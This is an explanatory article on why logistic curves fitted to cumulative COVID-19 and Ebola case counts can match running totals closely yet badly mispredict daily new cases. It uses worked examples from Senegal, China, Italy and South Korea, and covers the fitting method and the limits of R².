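# Logistic growth forecasts of epidemics: good fits to cumulative cases and poor forecasts of daily counts

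## What is a logistic forecast of an epidemic?

A forecaster makes a logistic forecast of an epidemic by fitting an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to the running total of reported cases and extending it past the last day of data. The curve can match the running total almost perfectly and still miss each day's new cases by a wide margin.

Diouf and Ndiaye (2020), in *Logistic growth model and modeling of factors for COVID-19 community case transmission*, fitted a logistic curve to about six months of Senegal's COVID-19 "community cases", meaning infections that are hard to trace to a source. The curve accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the running total. From 14 to 19 September 2020, it was only 3 to 5% above the actual total, but its daily figures for new cases were 27% to 600% too high. The largest percentage error was on 14 September, when the curve implied 35 new cases and the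 actual number was 5.

### Running totals and daily counts

The cumulative count, or running total, is the number of cases reported from the start of the outbreak up to a given day. The daily count is the number of new cases reported on one day. Adding up the daily counts gives the cumulative count, and subtracting yesterday's cumulative count from today's gives today's daily count. The example below uses invented counts for five days.

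| Day | Running total | Subtraction | Daily count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 − 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 − 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 23 | 23 − 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 − 23 | 9 |
| 5 | 47 | 47 − 32 | 15 |

New cases fell on day 4, but the running total still rose, as it does on any day with at least one new case. Real series behave the same way, with larger swings. *Predicting the Epidemiological Outbreak of the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (Alboaneen, Pranggono and colleagues, 2020) lists 119 new cases in Saudi Arabia on 22 March 2020, 51 the next day and 205 the day after. The running total rose from 511 to 562 to 767. A reader of the totals alone would hardly notice that the daily count had more than halved and then quadrupled.

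The same subtraction gives daily counts from a fitted curve. The curve's cumulative total for one day minus its total for the day before is its estimate of that day's new cases.

### What a reported case is

A reported case is an infection that a health authority has detected and counted, usually after a positive test. Untested people do not appear in the series, and Alboaneen and colleagues warn that without mass testing, confirmed cases may be only a subset of all infections. A forecast of the final size therefore predicts how many cases the authorities will report, which can be far below the number of people infected.

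The date attached to a case tends to be the day of the test, the day of the positive result or the day the report reached the public health authorities, according to *Bayesian back-calculation and nowcasting for line list data during the COVID-19 pandemic*. All of these come after the day of infection. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* lists the causes of the delay: symptoms take a while to appear, patients wait before seeking care, diagnosis takes time, field investigators find some cases late, and surveillance offices have to process the data. One day's count therefore includes people infected on many different days. Sorting cases by the onset of symptoms helps, but the most recent days then look too low until the late reports come in, a problem that *Near real-time surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic with incomplete data* calls "backfill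 bias".

Daily counts also often follow a weekly cycle. In *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases*, Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025) examined COVID-19 data from 200 countries and found lower reporting at weekends in most of them. In Israel, the dip fell on Friday and Saturday, which is the weekend there. The UK published two versions of its death figures, which allowed a direct check on the cause. Deaths sorted by the day officials recorded them had a strong weekly cycle, while the same deaths sorted by the date on the death certificate had no detectable cycle. The cycle in UK deaths therefore came from the recording. The cycle in case counts may also depend on which days people choose to seek a test.

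The weekly effect can be large. *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data* estimates that roughly 2 to 2.3 times as many tests were reported on a weekday as on a Sunday in one Massachusetts county. In *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that counts in 13 US states were lowest on Sundays and Mondays and highest on Thursdays and Fridays. Most states published their counts with a delay of a day or two, which could explain why the dip fell partly after the weekend. The pattern differed between states and between phases of the pandemic.

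Some breaks in a series come from changes in how cases are classified or reported. Wu, Darcet and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak*, excluded the Chinese province of Hubei partly because a change in the rules for classifying cases had made its February data inconsistent. They also removed a batch of prison infections that were added to the national figures on a single day, including 207 in Shandong province. Corrections can also lower the cumulative total, so that subtracting the previous day's total gives a negative number of new cases. Gallagher and colleagues discarded such days.

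Noise of this kind is one reason forecasters use running totals. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) fitted a logistic curve to running totals of Ebola cases in Liberia, rather than daily counts, to smooth out uncertain reporting and random variation. A smooth curve cannot reproduce a weekly zigzag, so some daily error would remain even if the curve matched the course of the epidemic exactly. But noise does not fully explain the Senegalese result, because it should make the curve too high on some days and too low on others, and in Senegal the curve was too high on all six days.

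### The S-shape and where it came from

The cumulative case count of a single epidemic wave tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Growth is nearly exponential at first, with the total rising by roughly the same percentage each day. That percentage later shrinks, and the total levels off at a plateau called the final size. Most cumulative epidemic curves have this shape, according to *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* (Ma, 2020), and the logistic curve is the simplest model that produces it. In this model, new cases are proportional to the total so far multiplied by the share of the final total still to come. Daily counts therefore form a single symmetric hump that peaks when the total reaches half its final size.

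The logistic curve was first used to describe human populations. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, traces it to the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst. Verhulst's teacher, the statistician Adolphe Quetelet, knew that exponential growth eventually leads to impossible populations, and asked him to look into the problem. Verhulst added a term for the increasing resistance to growth. In 1838 he published a short note showing that the curve agreed very well with the populations of France, Belgium, Essex and Russia up to 1833, and in 1845 he named it "logistic".

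Long before COVID-19, logistic curves that closely fitted past data gave limits that proved too low. In the 1845 paper, Verhulst drew the curve through three known population figures and got a limit of 6.6 million people for Belgium. He similarly got 40 million for France. By the time Cramer wrote, the two countries had 10.2 million and 58.7 million people. The American scientists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered the curve in 1920, unaware of Verhulst's work. Their curve fitted the US census well from 1790 to 1910 and put the limit at 197 million, but the population was about 270 million when Cramer wrote.

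In epidemiology, the population in the logistic model represents the cumulative number of cases, and the ceiling represents the final size of the epidemic. Chowell and colleagues used the curve during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, and in 2020 forecasters applied it to COVID-19 in China, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and many other places.

An epidemic's growth can slow for different reasons and still follow the same S-shaped logistic curve. *The study on the early warning period of varicella outbreaks*, which applies the logistic equation to chickenpox in the Chinese city of Changsha, attributes the slowing partly to immunity building up in the population. Immunity cannot have been the main cause in Liberia, where the forecast final size was about 0.1% of the population and nearly everyone remained susceptible. Chowell and colleagues pointed instead to changes in behaviour and to public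 health measures. The cause matters to a forecaster because people can relax their precautions and governments can lift their measures, and cases may then start to climb again.

### Phenomenological models and transmission models

The logistic curve is a phenomenological model, meaning that it describes the shape of the case curve without representing how infection spreads. Transmission models, also called mechanistic or compartmental models, calculate cases from how infection spreads. The SIR model divides the population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people and calculates how quickly they move from one group to the next. The SEIR model adds a group of exposed people, who are infected but cannot yet infect others.

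Forecasters who are short of data often prefer phenomenological models, mainly because they have fewer unknowns. The logistic curve has three: the growth rate, the final size and the starting level. Even the basic SIR model, as Ma sets it up, needs a transmission rate, a recovery rate, the initial share of infectious people and the population size, and realistic versions need many more. Chowell and colleagues compared their Ebola forecast with a transmission model whose developers had estimated six parameters from ten observations. They suspected that the larger model had missed a recent decline in transmission because it had too many parameters for so few observations.

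A second reason is that early in an outbreak nobody knows enough to specify a transmission model properly. *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19* notes, referring to SARS and Ebola, that knowledge of how a new disease spreads may develop slowly. The first assumptions can therefore turn out to be wrong, and some, such as the assumption that everyone in a population mixes at random, are doubtful from the start. Wu and colleagues argue that transmission models can give an "illusion of precision" when the statistics are unreliable, and that a cruder model is then more robust.

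This supports using the logistic curve as a stopgap. Chowell and colleagues, who use the curve, call transmission models "ultimately preferable", mainly because they can be used to test interventions. A logistic curve has no term for closing schools or isolating patients, so it cannot predict the effect of either. A simpler model also doesn't always give more stable estimates. Ma simulated an epidemic with an SEIR model and then estimated its initial growth rate with several others. The SIR model gave stable estimates however much of the epidemic Ma included, even though it ignored the delay before infected people become infectious. The logistic curve gave stable estimates only with data up to the peak.

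### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

In-sample fit is how closely the curve matches the data used to estimate it. An out-of-sample forecast predicts days whose data were not used in the estimate. In *Evaluating short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases among different epidemiological models*, Li, Bedi and colleagues (2021) separated the two by fitting each model to an initial stretch of days, scoring it on the next three, and then repeating the process with a later cutoff. The last day of data in a fit is the forecast origin, and the number of days predicted beyond it is the horizon.

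R² is the share of the variation in the fitted data that the curve accounts for. It measures only in-sample fit, but forecasters have sometimes treated it as evidence that a curve will predict well. Kartono, Wahyudi and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting of the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Epidemic*, fitted logistic curves to five countries, obtained R² values above 95%, and concluded that their estimates were good for predicting the pandemic. For Saudi Arabia, they used data up to 23 December 2020 and found a final size of 361,010 cases, very close to the reported total of 361,178. But cases had already reached that total by the end of the period they fitted. Alboaneen and colleagues had the harder task of forecasting in May, when their data ended at 49,176 cases. Their logistic curve gave a final size of around 69,000, less than a fifth of the December total.

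The six days in Senegal were in-sample too, since Diouf and Ndiaye had included them in the fit. The daily errors of up to 600% therefore arose on days that the curve had already "seen". For a real forecast one has to look at 25 September, six days after the last total in their table. The curve predicted a running total of 3,993 and the actual figure was 3,697, an error of 8%. It predicted 29 new cases and there were 15, an error of 93%. (Diouf and Ndiaye give 7% and 48%, because at this point they divide by the predicted number instead of the actual one.)

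People generally want a logistic forecast to give them next week's counts, the peak date and the final size. Hospitals need next week's counts to plan beds and staff, and forecasters calculate them by subtracting successive points on the extended curve. The peak date is the day on which the curve is steepest, and the final size is the level at which it flattens. Next week's counts can be checked within a week, but a peak date takes longer to confirm because a fall in daily counts may be only a pause. Alboaneen and colleagues' curve put the Saudi peak at 7 May 2020, when the country reported 1,793 new cases. On 15 May, the last day of their data, the country reported 2,307, its highest daily count up to then.

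## How does the fit give a final size and a peak date?

The logistic curve has three unknowns: the final size K, the growth rate r, and a constant A that sets the starting level. A fitting program adjusts them until the curve is as close as possible to the reported running totals. The fitted K is the forecast of the final size, and a formula gives the peak date from A and r.

### The equation behind the curve

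The curve comes from an equation for how fast the running total C grows:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K)

The left side is the number of new cases per day at time t. On the right, rC is what that number would be without a ceiling. With r = 0.1 per day, 100 cases would lead to 10 new cases a day and 200 cases to 20. The factor in brackets is the share of the final total still to come. It is close to 1 early in the outbreak, falls to one half when cumulative cases reach half of K, and is zero at K, where growth stops.

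The logistic model assumes that growth per case falls linearly as the number of cases rises, as Batista explains in *Estimation of the final size of the COVID-19 epidemic*. Nothing in the biology of infection requires a linear fall. The cumulative count C also includes people who recovered weeks ago and no longer infect anyone, so rC does not represent transmission. The logistic equation is still partly linked to transmission models. Wu and colleagues note that exponential growth is the first-order approximation to the growth phase of an SIR epidemic, and that the logistic equation is the second-order approximation, which includes the initial slowing. Both approximations cover only the growth phase, so they give no reason to expect a logistic decline.

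The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow the ratio of cases still to come to cases so far, (K − C)/C. This ratio equals K/C − 1, so its rate of change is −(K/C²) × dC/dt. Substituting the logistic equation for dC/dt turns this into −r(K − C)/C, which means that the ratio shrinks exponentially at rate r. If the outbreak starts with C0 cases on day 0, then

(K − C)/C = A exp(−rt), where A = (K − C0)/C0

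and rearranging for C gives the logistic curve:

C = K/(1 + A exp(−rt))

While C is tiny compared with K, the curve is nearly C0 exp(rt), an exponential that does not contain K. Pelinovsky, Kurkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Logistic equation and COVID-19* that a forecaster can therefore estimate r from early data but can estimate K only once the totals have noticeably departed from exponential growth.

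### The peak and the mirror-image decline

New cases per day are highest where rC(1 − C/K) is largest. Plotted against C, this expression is a parabola that is zero at C = 0 and at C = K, so its top lies halfway between them, at K/2. Putting K/2 into the equation gives a peak of r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4 cases per day. At that moment the cases still to come equal the cases so far, so A exp(−rt) = 1, and the peak time is

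t = ln(A)/r

A depends on the final size, K, so the peak date does too. If r and the starting total stay the same, doubling K doubles the peak daily count and delays the peak by about ln(2)/r days, or about a week when r is 0.1. An error in the final size therefore tends to produce an error in the peak date.

The decline in daily cases has to mirror the rise. At s days after the peak, the ratio of cases to come to cases so far is exp(−rs), and at s days before the peak it was exp(rs). The totals at these two moments are K/(1 + exp(−rs)) and K/(1 + exp(rs)), which add up to K. The number of cases still to come s days after the peak therefore equals the number already reported s days before it, and the daily rate is the same at both moments. Bâldea (2020), in *What Can We Learn from the Time Evolution of COVID-19 Epidemic*, writes the daily rate as rK/4 multiplied by sech²(r(t − peak time)/2),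 where sech² is a symmetric hump with a height of 1 at its centre.

The parameter r therefore controls both how fast cases rise and how fast they fall, so the logistic curve can't represent a decline that is slower than the rise. Richards and Gompertz curves can. Real outbreaks often decline slowly, and Wu and colleagues found that cases in western countries took longer to fall after the peak than in most Chinese provinces. In his notes to *fitVirusXX*, a program that fits outbreaks with several waves, Batista warns that when cases rise quickly, the fitted wave is narrow and its symmetry gives the impression that the wave will soon end.

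### A worked example

If K = 10,000, r = 0.1 per day and A = 99, the starting total is 10,000/(1 + 99) = 100 cases. New cases peak at ln(99)/0.1 = 45.95 days, when the total is 5,000 and the rate is 0.1 × 10,000/4 = 250 cases a day.

For day 20, exp(−0.1 × 20) is 0.1353. Multiplying by 99 and adding 1 gives 14.40, and dividing 10,000 by 14.40 gives a running total of 695 cases. The same calculation for day 19 gives 633, so the daily count on day 20 is 62. The equation gives a higher rate, 65 a day, because it describes the rate at the end of day 20, and the rate was rising throughout the day.

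| Day | Running total | Daily count | Growth per existing case, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 9.9% |
| 20 | 695 | 62 | 9.3% |
| 46 | 5,012 | 250 | 5.0% |
| 70 | 9,172 | 79 | 0.8% |

The last column is r(1 − C/K). The daily counts are symmetric around the peak, so day 23 and day 70, which are about equally far from it, have nearly the same number of new cases (80 and 79). Most cases occur between 2/r days before the peak and 2/r days after it, as the total climbs from about 12% to 88% of K. Here that period is the 40 days from day 26 to day 66.

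### How fitVirus fits the curve

The forecaster has to estimate K, r and A from the totals. Milan Batista of the University of Ljubljana wrote a widely noticed MATLAB program for this, fitVirus. *Estimation of the final size of the second phase of coronavirus epidemic* (Batista, 2020) explains how it works. Batista preferred the logistic curve to the SIR model partly because the curve has an explicit formula, whereas an SIR fit has to solve a system of differential equations at every step of the search.

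The program first needs rough starting values. It takes the first, middle and last running totals, C1, C2 and C3, which are equally spaced in time, and finds the one logistic curve that passes through all three. The final size of that curve is

K = C2(C1C2 + C2C3 − 2C1C3)/(C2² − C1C3)

and similar formulas give r and A. Batista cites Verhulst for the solution. In the worked example, the totals on days 0, 35 and 70 are 100, 2,507 and 9,172, and the formula returns 10,000.

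The formula fails if C2² is not larger than C1C3. This happens when the total has grown by at least as large a factor in the second half of the data as in the first, so that there is no sign yet of a ceiling. FitVirus then uses default values instead, as it did for the world outside China on 11 March 2020, when its first guess at K was the latest total, 45,411.

The second step is nonlinear least squares. For each day, the program squares the difference between the reported total and the curve's total. It then adjusts K, r and A to make the sum of these squares as small as possible. FitVirus uses two standard MATLAB functions for this search, *lsqcurvefit* and *fitnlm*. No formula gives the best values directly, so *fitnlm* improves the starting values step by step until further steps hardly change the result.

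The sum of squares measures the curve's distance from the running total in cases, not as a percentage. An error of 100 cases adds 10,000 to the sum whether the total is 500 or 50,000, although it is 20% of the first and 0.2% of the second. Because errors are squared, one error of 200 cases adds as much as four errors of 100. The search will therefore select a curve with large percentage errors in the small early totals if this brings it a little closer to the large later ones.

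The criterion also does not directly account for daily counts. Suppose one outbreak's reported totals are 50 cases below the curve on each of ten days, while another's alternate daily between 50 above and 50 below. Both patterns add 25,000 to the sum of squares. But from the second day on, the curve's daily counts are exactly right for the first outbreak and wrong by 100 cases every day for the second. Forecasters can apply the same criterion to daily counts instead, as Wu and colleagues did.

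Giving every day equal weight makes sense if the errors are equally large on average throughout the outbreak. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, describe the usual assumption for growth models, which is that observations are normally distributed around the curve with a constant spread. They add that a different error model may suit data whose scatter grows with their size. The *fitnlm* function assumes a constant spread unless the user chooses otherwise. The usual calculation also treats the errors as independent, which is doubtful for running totals because each total includes all the earlier cases.

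Third, the function calculates a standard error for each estimate. It works out how much the curve would move on each day if K, r or A changed slightly, and combines this with the size of the errors remaining after the fit. If changing K would barely move the curve over the days with data, many values of K fit almost equally well, so K's standard error is large.

Sean's (2020) MathWorks blog post *Fit Virus* gives the program's results for South Korea and Italy, based on data up to 11 March 2020.

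| | South Korea | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Latest running total | 7,869 | 12,462 |
| Starting value of K | 7,940 | 15,179 |
| Fitted K | 7,944 | 29,124 |
| Standard error of K | 88 | 4,017 |
| Fitted r (per day) | 0.375 | 0.261 |
| Fitted A | 93.7 | 150.5 |
| Peak date | 1 March | 12 March |

The peak dates follow from the formula. For South Korea, ln(93.7)/0.375 is about 12 days, which puts the peak on 1 March, since the series began on 18 February. The peak height, rK/4, is 744 cases a day.

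The standard error of K was about 1% of the estimate for South Korea and 14% for Italy, even though R² was 0.998 for both. South Korea's data covered the rise and most of the levelling off. Italy's total had not yet reached half of the fitted K, so the fit extrapolated the whole second half of the curve from the first.

The starting values can be rough. Italy's fitted K was almost twice its starting value. South Korea's starting value for r was 5.12, which is the growth over the 11 days between the chosen points rather than over one day. The search still arrived at 0.375.

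Batista's published ranges extend roughly one standard error on each side of the estimate. For China he gave a final size of about 81,000 ± 500, with a standard error of 489. Even if the errors were normal and independent and the epidemic followed a logistic curve, a range of this width would contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time. The standard error also doesn't include any error from the curve having the wrong shape.

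The last step is to repeat the procedure each day with the new total added, which produces a series of estimates of K. On the *fitVirus* download page, Batista calls results useless if they fail minimum criteria, such as an R² above 0.8. This threshold is low, and every daily fit in the output for South Korea and Italy exceeded it. The series of estimates is more informative. Batista reads convergence as a sign that the epidemic is under control, and a departure from the predicted curve as a possible sign that it is escaping control.

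If the series is converging, a formula called the Shanks transformation can estimate its limit from three successive values:

(K1K3 − K2²)/(K1 + K3 − 2K2)

For example, estimates of 8,000, 9,000 and 9,500 give a limit of 10,000, because each gap is half the one before. Batista cautions that this step is not based on any natural law, and that the limit is useless if it is lower than the number of cases already reported.

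### The final size as a point on a straight line

Dividing the logistic equation by C gives growth per existing case:

(dC/dt)/C = r − (r/K)C

In the logistic model, the daily count divided by the running total falls in a straight line as the running total grows. This ratio starts at r when the total is near zero, falls by r/K with each additional case, and reaches zero at K. A forecaster can therefore estimate K without fitting an S-shaped curve, by plotting the ratio against the running total, drawing a straight line through the points and extending it to the horizontal axis.

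In the worked example, growth per case falls by one percentage point for every 1,000 cases. On day 46, it is 4.99% with 5,012 cases, so the line reaches zero after another 4,988 cases, at a final size of 10,000.

On this plot, K is an extrapolation, and the further the line has to be extended, the more an error in the data can change K. With data only up to day 20, the points cover totals from 100 to 695, and growth per case falls only from 9.9% to 9.3%. The forecaster has to extend the line to more than 14 times the latest total. If noise made the last figure 9.6% instead of 9.3%, a line through the two end points would reach zero at about 19,700 cases, nearly twice the true K. The same error of 0.3 percentage points on day 70 would matter much less, because the line would already be close to the axis.

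*Predicting the ultimate outcome of the COVID-19 outbreak in Italy* (Vattay, 2020) gives a mathematical reason to expect growth per case, plotted against total cases, to follow a straight line near the end of an outbreak. If growth per case depends smoothly on the total and falls to zero at some limit, almost any such curve looks straight close to that limit, just as a short piece of a circle does. The curve may bend further away, so the argument supports the extrapolation best when little of the outbreak remains to be forecast.

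Bâldea plotted growth per case against total cases for Slovenia in spring 2020 and found a roughly linear decline from about 18 March. The line reached zero growth at 1,470 cases, which is the predicted final size, and the country had reported 1,468 by 24 May. The agreement shows that the later part of the outbreak was close to logistic, but it is hardly a test of forecasting because only two cases were left to predict.

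Bâldea mainly wanted to know whether r stays constant. If an outbreak is logistic, fits to different stretches of the data should give the same K and r, apart from statistical error. But in Slovenia r changed from 0.464 per day at the start to 0.122 during lockdown and 0.140 after restrictions eased. He argues that a good-looking S-shaped fit is therefore not enough to validate the model, and that the plot of growth per case is a better check because a change in r appears as a break in the line.

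Other data have the same problem. Wu and colleagues needed two lines for mainland China outside Hubei, one up to 1 February 2020 and another from 2 February. Pelinovsky and colleagues plotted daily counts against running totals and fitted a parabola. It accounted for 81 to 94% of the variation in daily counts in Austria, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Italy and Turkey, but only 55% in South Korea. They also rearranged the equation to calculate r for each day. The value should have been constant, but its standard deviation was about 60% of the average in Austria and 70% in Switzerland.

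A change in the line's slope can greatly change the estimate of K. Vattay applied the method to deaths in Italy, starting with data from 9 March 2020, when the lockdown in Lombardy began, to 17 March. Growth per death was falling by about 4 percentage points for every 1,000 deaths, and the line reached zero at 5,996 deaths. From 17 to 30 March, growth fell by only 0.8 percentage points per 1,000 deaths, and the new line reached zero at 19,557. Vattay suspected that hospitals had reached capacity, so that a larger share of infected people were dying. The first line gave no sign that the slope would change, and by 30 March Italy had already recorded 11,591 deaths, almost twice the final total predicted from that line.

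## Why can a near-perfect fit miss the daily counts so badly?

The error in a forecast of one day's new cases equals the change in the cumulative error since the day before. That change can be tiny compared with thousands of cumulative cases and still be larger than the day's count. It barely lowers R², which measures the curve's errors relative to the much larger rise in the total. Daily counts are also noisy, so even the best possible forecast would miss many of them. The published figures for Senegal are detailed enough to show how much the curve's errors and the noise each contributed.

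### The Senegal forecast in full

Diouf and Ndiaye used 184 days of data, starting on 21 March 2020, when Senegal detected its first community case. Community cases rose from 109 in March and April to 709 in May and June and 2,384 in July and August. Diouf and Ndiaye link the summer surge to Tabaski (Eid al-Adha) on 31 July, when families visit each other's homes. The government tightened its measures at the end of August, and cases declined in September.

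The fitted curve had a final size K of 5,079 cases (standard error 129), a growth rate r of 0.0342 per day and a constant A of 173. Its R² was 0.995, and its root mean squared error, which measures the typical distance between the curve and the reported total, was 86.4 cases. Diouf and Ndiaye concluded that the final size would be about 5,100 ± 130 cases and that the epidemic seemed to be in its "ending stage".

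The table gives their figures for the last six days of data. The column headed "Gap" is the curve's total minus the reported total.

| September 2020 | Reported total | Curve's total | Gap | Error in total | Reported new cases | Curve's new cases | Error in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3,527 | 3,638 | 111 | 3.15% | 5 | 35 | 600% |
| 15 | 3,545 | 3,673 | 128 | 3.61% | 18 | 35 | 94% |
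| 16 | 3,568 | 3,708 | 140 | 3.92% | 23 | 35 | 52% |
| 17 | 3,587 | 3,742 | 155 | 4.32% | 19 | 34 | 79% |
| 18 | 3,613 | 3,775 | 162 | 4.48% | 26 | 33 | 27% |
| 19 | 3,625 | 3,808 | 183 | 5.05% | 12 | 33 | 175% |

Over the six days, the curve implied 205 new cases, but Senegal reported 103. This twofold overestimate is more serious than the 600% error on 14 September because it cannot be the result of one odd day.

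### Checking the published figures

Diouf and Ndiaye present the table as short-term forecasting, but its errors are residuals from days used to fit the model, and a real forecast could easily have larger errors. They also write that the actual and forecast totals agree "within 3%", but all six errors are above 3% and the last is above 5%.

They check only one real forecast, for 25 September, and calculate its error by dividing by the predicted number instead of the reported one. This roughly halves the error they give for the daily count. Dividing by the prediction lowers the error most when the forecast is far too high. The 600% error for 14 September would have been 86% if they had divided by the predicted 35 cases.

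A single day is also a poor summary of the forecast. Between 19 September, the last day of data, and 25 September, the reported total rose by 72 cases while the curve rose by 185, so the curve overestimated new cases by 157%. The curve's total was already 183 cases too high on 19 September (the jump-off error), and the forecast period added 113, making it 296 too high on 25 September.

Diouf and Ndiaye put the peak on 12 August, but their parameters give a peak time of ln(173.03)/0.034157, or 151 days after the first day of data, which is about 18 August. The date is uncertain by a day because the table labels the 184th day 19 September, whereas 184 days starting on 21 March end on 20 September.

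The description "ending stage" is doubtful too. By 19 September, Senegal had reported only 71% of the fitted final size, and the curve still predicted 32 cases for the next day. Batista's note on China has nearly the same wording, but China had reported more than 99% of its fitted final size when Batista wrote that its epidemic was ending. Batista defines the "ending phase" as the period after twice the peak time, which for Senegal would begin around day 302.

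### How a small error in the total becomes a large daily error

Both the curve's daily counts and the reported ones are differences between successive totals. Subtracting the reported count from the curve's gives

daily error = today's gap − yesterday's gap

The error in a day's count equals the change in the gap since the previous day, however large the gap is. In the Senegal table, the gap grew from 111 to 128 cases between 14 and 15 September, so the daily error on 15 September was 17 cases. A curve that stayed exactly 500 cases too high would give perfect daily counts, but if a curve's gap jumped from 0 to 30 cases in one day, it would miss that day's count by 30.

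To turn the daily error into a percentage, one has to divide it by the day's reported cases, c, instead of the running total, C:

daily error/c = (daily error/C) × (C/c)

The last factor, C/c, is the running total divided by the day's count. On 14 September it was 3,527/5, or about 705. The miss of 30 cases was 0.85% of the running total, and multiplying by 705 gives 600% of the day's count. On 18 September the factor was 139, so a miss of 7 cases, or 0.19% of the running total, was 27% of the day's count.

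The logistic equation shows how this factor changes during an outbreak. New cases per day are rC(1 − C/K), so

C/c ≈ 1/(r(1 − C/K))

With Senegal's r, the factor is about 29 at the start, 59 at the peak and 117 when the total reaches three quarters of K. It then grows without limit as new cases approach zero. In percentage terms, totals are therefore easiest to predict late in an outbreak, when daily counts are hardest to predict. With a total of 3,600 and 18 new cases a day, the factor is 200. The daily error then stays under 10% only if the gap between the fitted and actual totals changes by less than 1.8 cases a day, or 0.05% of the total.

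In a simple invented example, the predicted and reported totals both start at 1,000 cases. The curve predicts 20 new cases every day, while the authorities report 10 and 30 on alternate days. The daily prediction is always wrong by 10 cases, but the totals never differ by more than 10, or about 1%, because each high count cancels the low count before it.

| Day | Reported new cases | Curve's new cases | Reported total | Curve's total | Gap |
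|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 1,010 | 1,020 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 1,040 | 1,040 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,050 | 1,060 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 0 |

The total is never wrong by more than 1%, even though the daily figure is alternately 100% too high and 33% too low, because low days and high days cancel when the counts are added up. Pelinovsky and colleagues note that the cumulative curve is the integral of the daily curve and is therefore smoother.

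Senegal's errors did not cancel like this. The gap between the predicted and actual totals widened every day, from 81 cases on 13 September to 183 on 19 September, because the curve's daily counts fell more slowly than the real ones. This drift is still hard to see in the running total, because 17 extra cases a day is only about half a percent of 3,600. The error in the total rose only from 3% to 5% over those days, while the curve predicted twice as many new cases as occurred.

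### China: a total too high and daily counts too low

The two errors can have opposite signs. In March 2020, Batista published a similar table for China, with data up to 2 March and forecasts up to 7 March. Three of the National Health Commission's daily briefings, *March 5* (2020), *March 7* (2020) and *March 8* (2020), give enough information to work out the actual counts for all five forecast days. In the table below, a plus sign means that the curve was too high.

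| 2020 | Reported total | Curve's total | Error in total | Reported new cases | Curve's new cases | Error in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 79,251 | 79,814 | +0.71% | 427 | 232 | −46% |
| 29 February | 79,824 | 80,000 | +0.22% | 573 | 186 | −68% |
| 1 March | 80,026 | 80,149 | +0.15% | 202 | 149 | −26% |
| 2 March | 80,151 | 80,268 | +0.15% | 125 | 119 | −5% |
| 3 March (forecast) | 80,270 | 80,363 | +0.12% | 119 | 95 | −20% |
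| 4 March (forecast) | 80,409 | 80,439 | +0.04% | 139 | 76 | −45% |
| 5 March (forecast) | 80,552 | 80,500 | −0.06% | 143 | 61 | −57% |
| 6 March (forecast) | 80,651 | 80,549 | −0.13% | 99 | 49 | −51% |
| 7 March (forecast) | 80,695 | 80,588 | −0.13% | 44 | 39 | −11% |

Until 4 March, the curve overestimated the total number of cases but underestimated the new cases each day. The reported total therefore grew faster than the curve, and the gap between them shrank. On 4 March the gap was only 30 cases, even though the curve predicted barely half of that day's new cases. On 5 March the gap changed by 82 cases. This was only 0.1% of the total, but the total was 563 times the number of new cases that day, so the error in the daily count was 57%.

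In his text, Batista mentions only the forecast for 7 March, which had an error of 0.1% for cumulative cases and 11% for daily cases. It was the last day in his table and happened to have the smallest daily error of the five forecast days. Over all five days, the curve predicted 320 new cases and China reported 544, so the forecast was 41% too low.

His summary has the same kinds of slip as the Senegalese one. He writes that daily errors range from 13% to 300%, but those in his table range from 4.8% to 67.5%. Some of the printed errors in the totals are also wrong. For South Korea on 28 February, he gives an error of 29.7% for a predicted total of 2,393 against a reported 2,337, but the correct figure is 2.4%. The China table and its mismatched description are unchanged in his revised version, *Estimation of the final size of the second phase of the coronavirus* (Batista, 2020). This version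 adds a useful warning that near the end of an epidemic the actual number of cases may be slightly larger than the logistic curve predicts. The difference was slight for the total, but the curve's predictions of daily counts in early March were often too low by about half.

### Why R² stays high

R² is one minus the ratio of two sums:

R² = 1 − Σ(reported − fitted)²/Σ(reported − mean)²

The numerator is the sum of the curve's squared errors. The denominator is the sum of the squared errors of a flat line drawn at the average of the reported values. R² therefore compares the curve with a flat line.

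R² compares a curve's errors with those of a flat line at the mean, which fits a running total badly. Senegal's total rose from 1 to 3,625, and its published R² of 0.995 and root mean squared error of 86 cases together imply that the totals typically differed from their mean by about 1,200 cases. The curve's typical error was therefore about 7% of the flat line's. R² is 1 minus the square of that ratio, so the error lowers it by only 0.005. But Senegal reported an average of only 20 community cases a day, so an error of 86 cases equals more than four days of cases at the average rate.

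In early February 2020, a Reddit user noticed that China's total cases followed a quadratic curve with an R² of 0.9995 and suggested that the government had invented the data. *Quadratic models and un falsified data*, a LessWrong post, points out that R² compares the curve with a flat line, which would mean no new cases during the whole period, so beating it proves little. In the post, fitting the same model to new cases per day lowered R² to 0.96. A power law did equally well. The quadratic pattern broke down soon after the Reddit user noticed it, and the curve implied negative numbers of new cases before the fitted period.

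The drop in R² can be much larger. If the invented series above starts from zero and runs for 100 days, the curve has an R² of 0.99985 for the running total. The same curve has an R² of exactly zero for the daily counts of the same outbreak, because it predicts the average daily count, 20 cases, every day.

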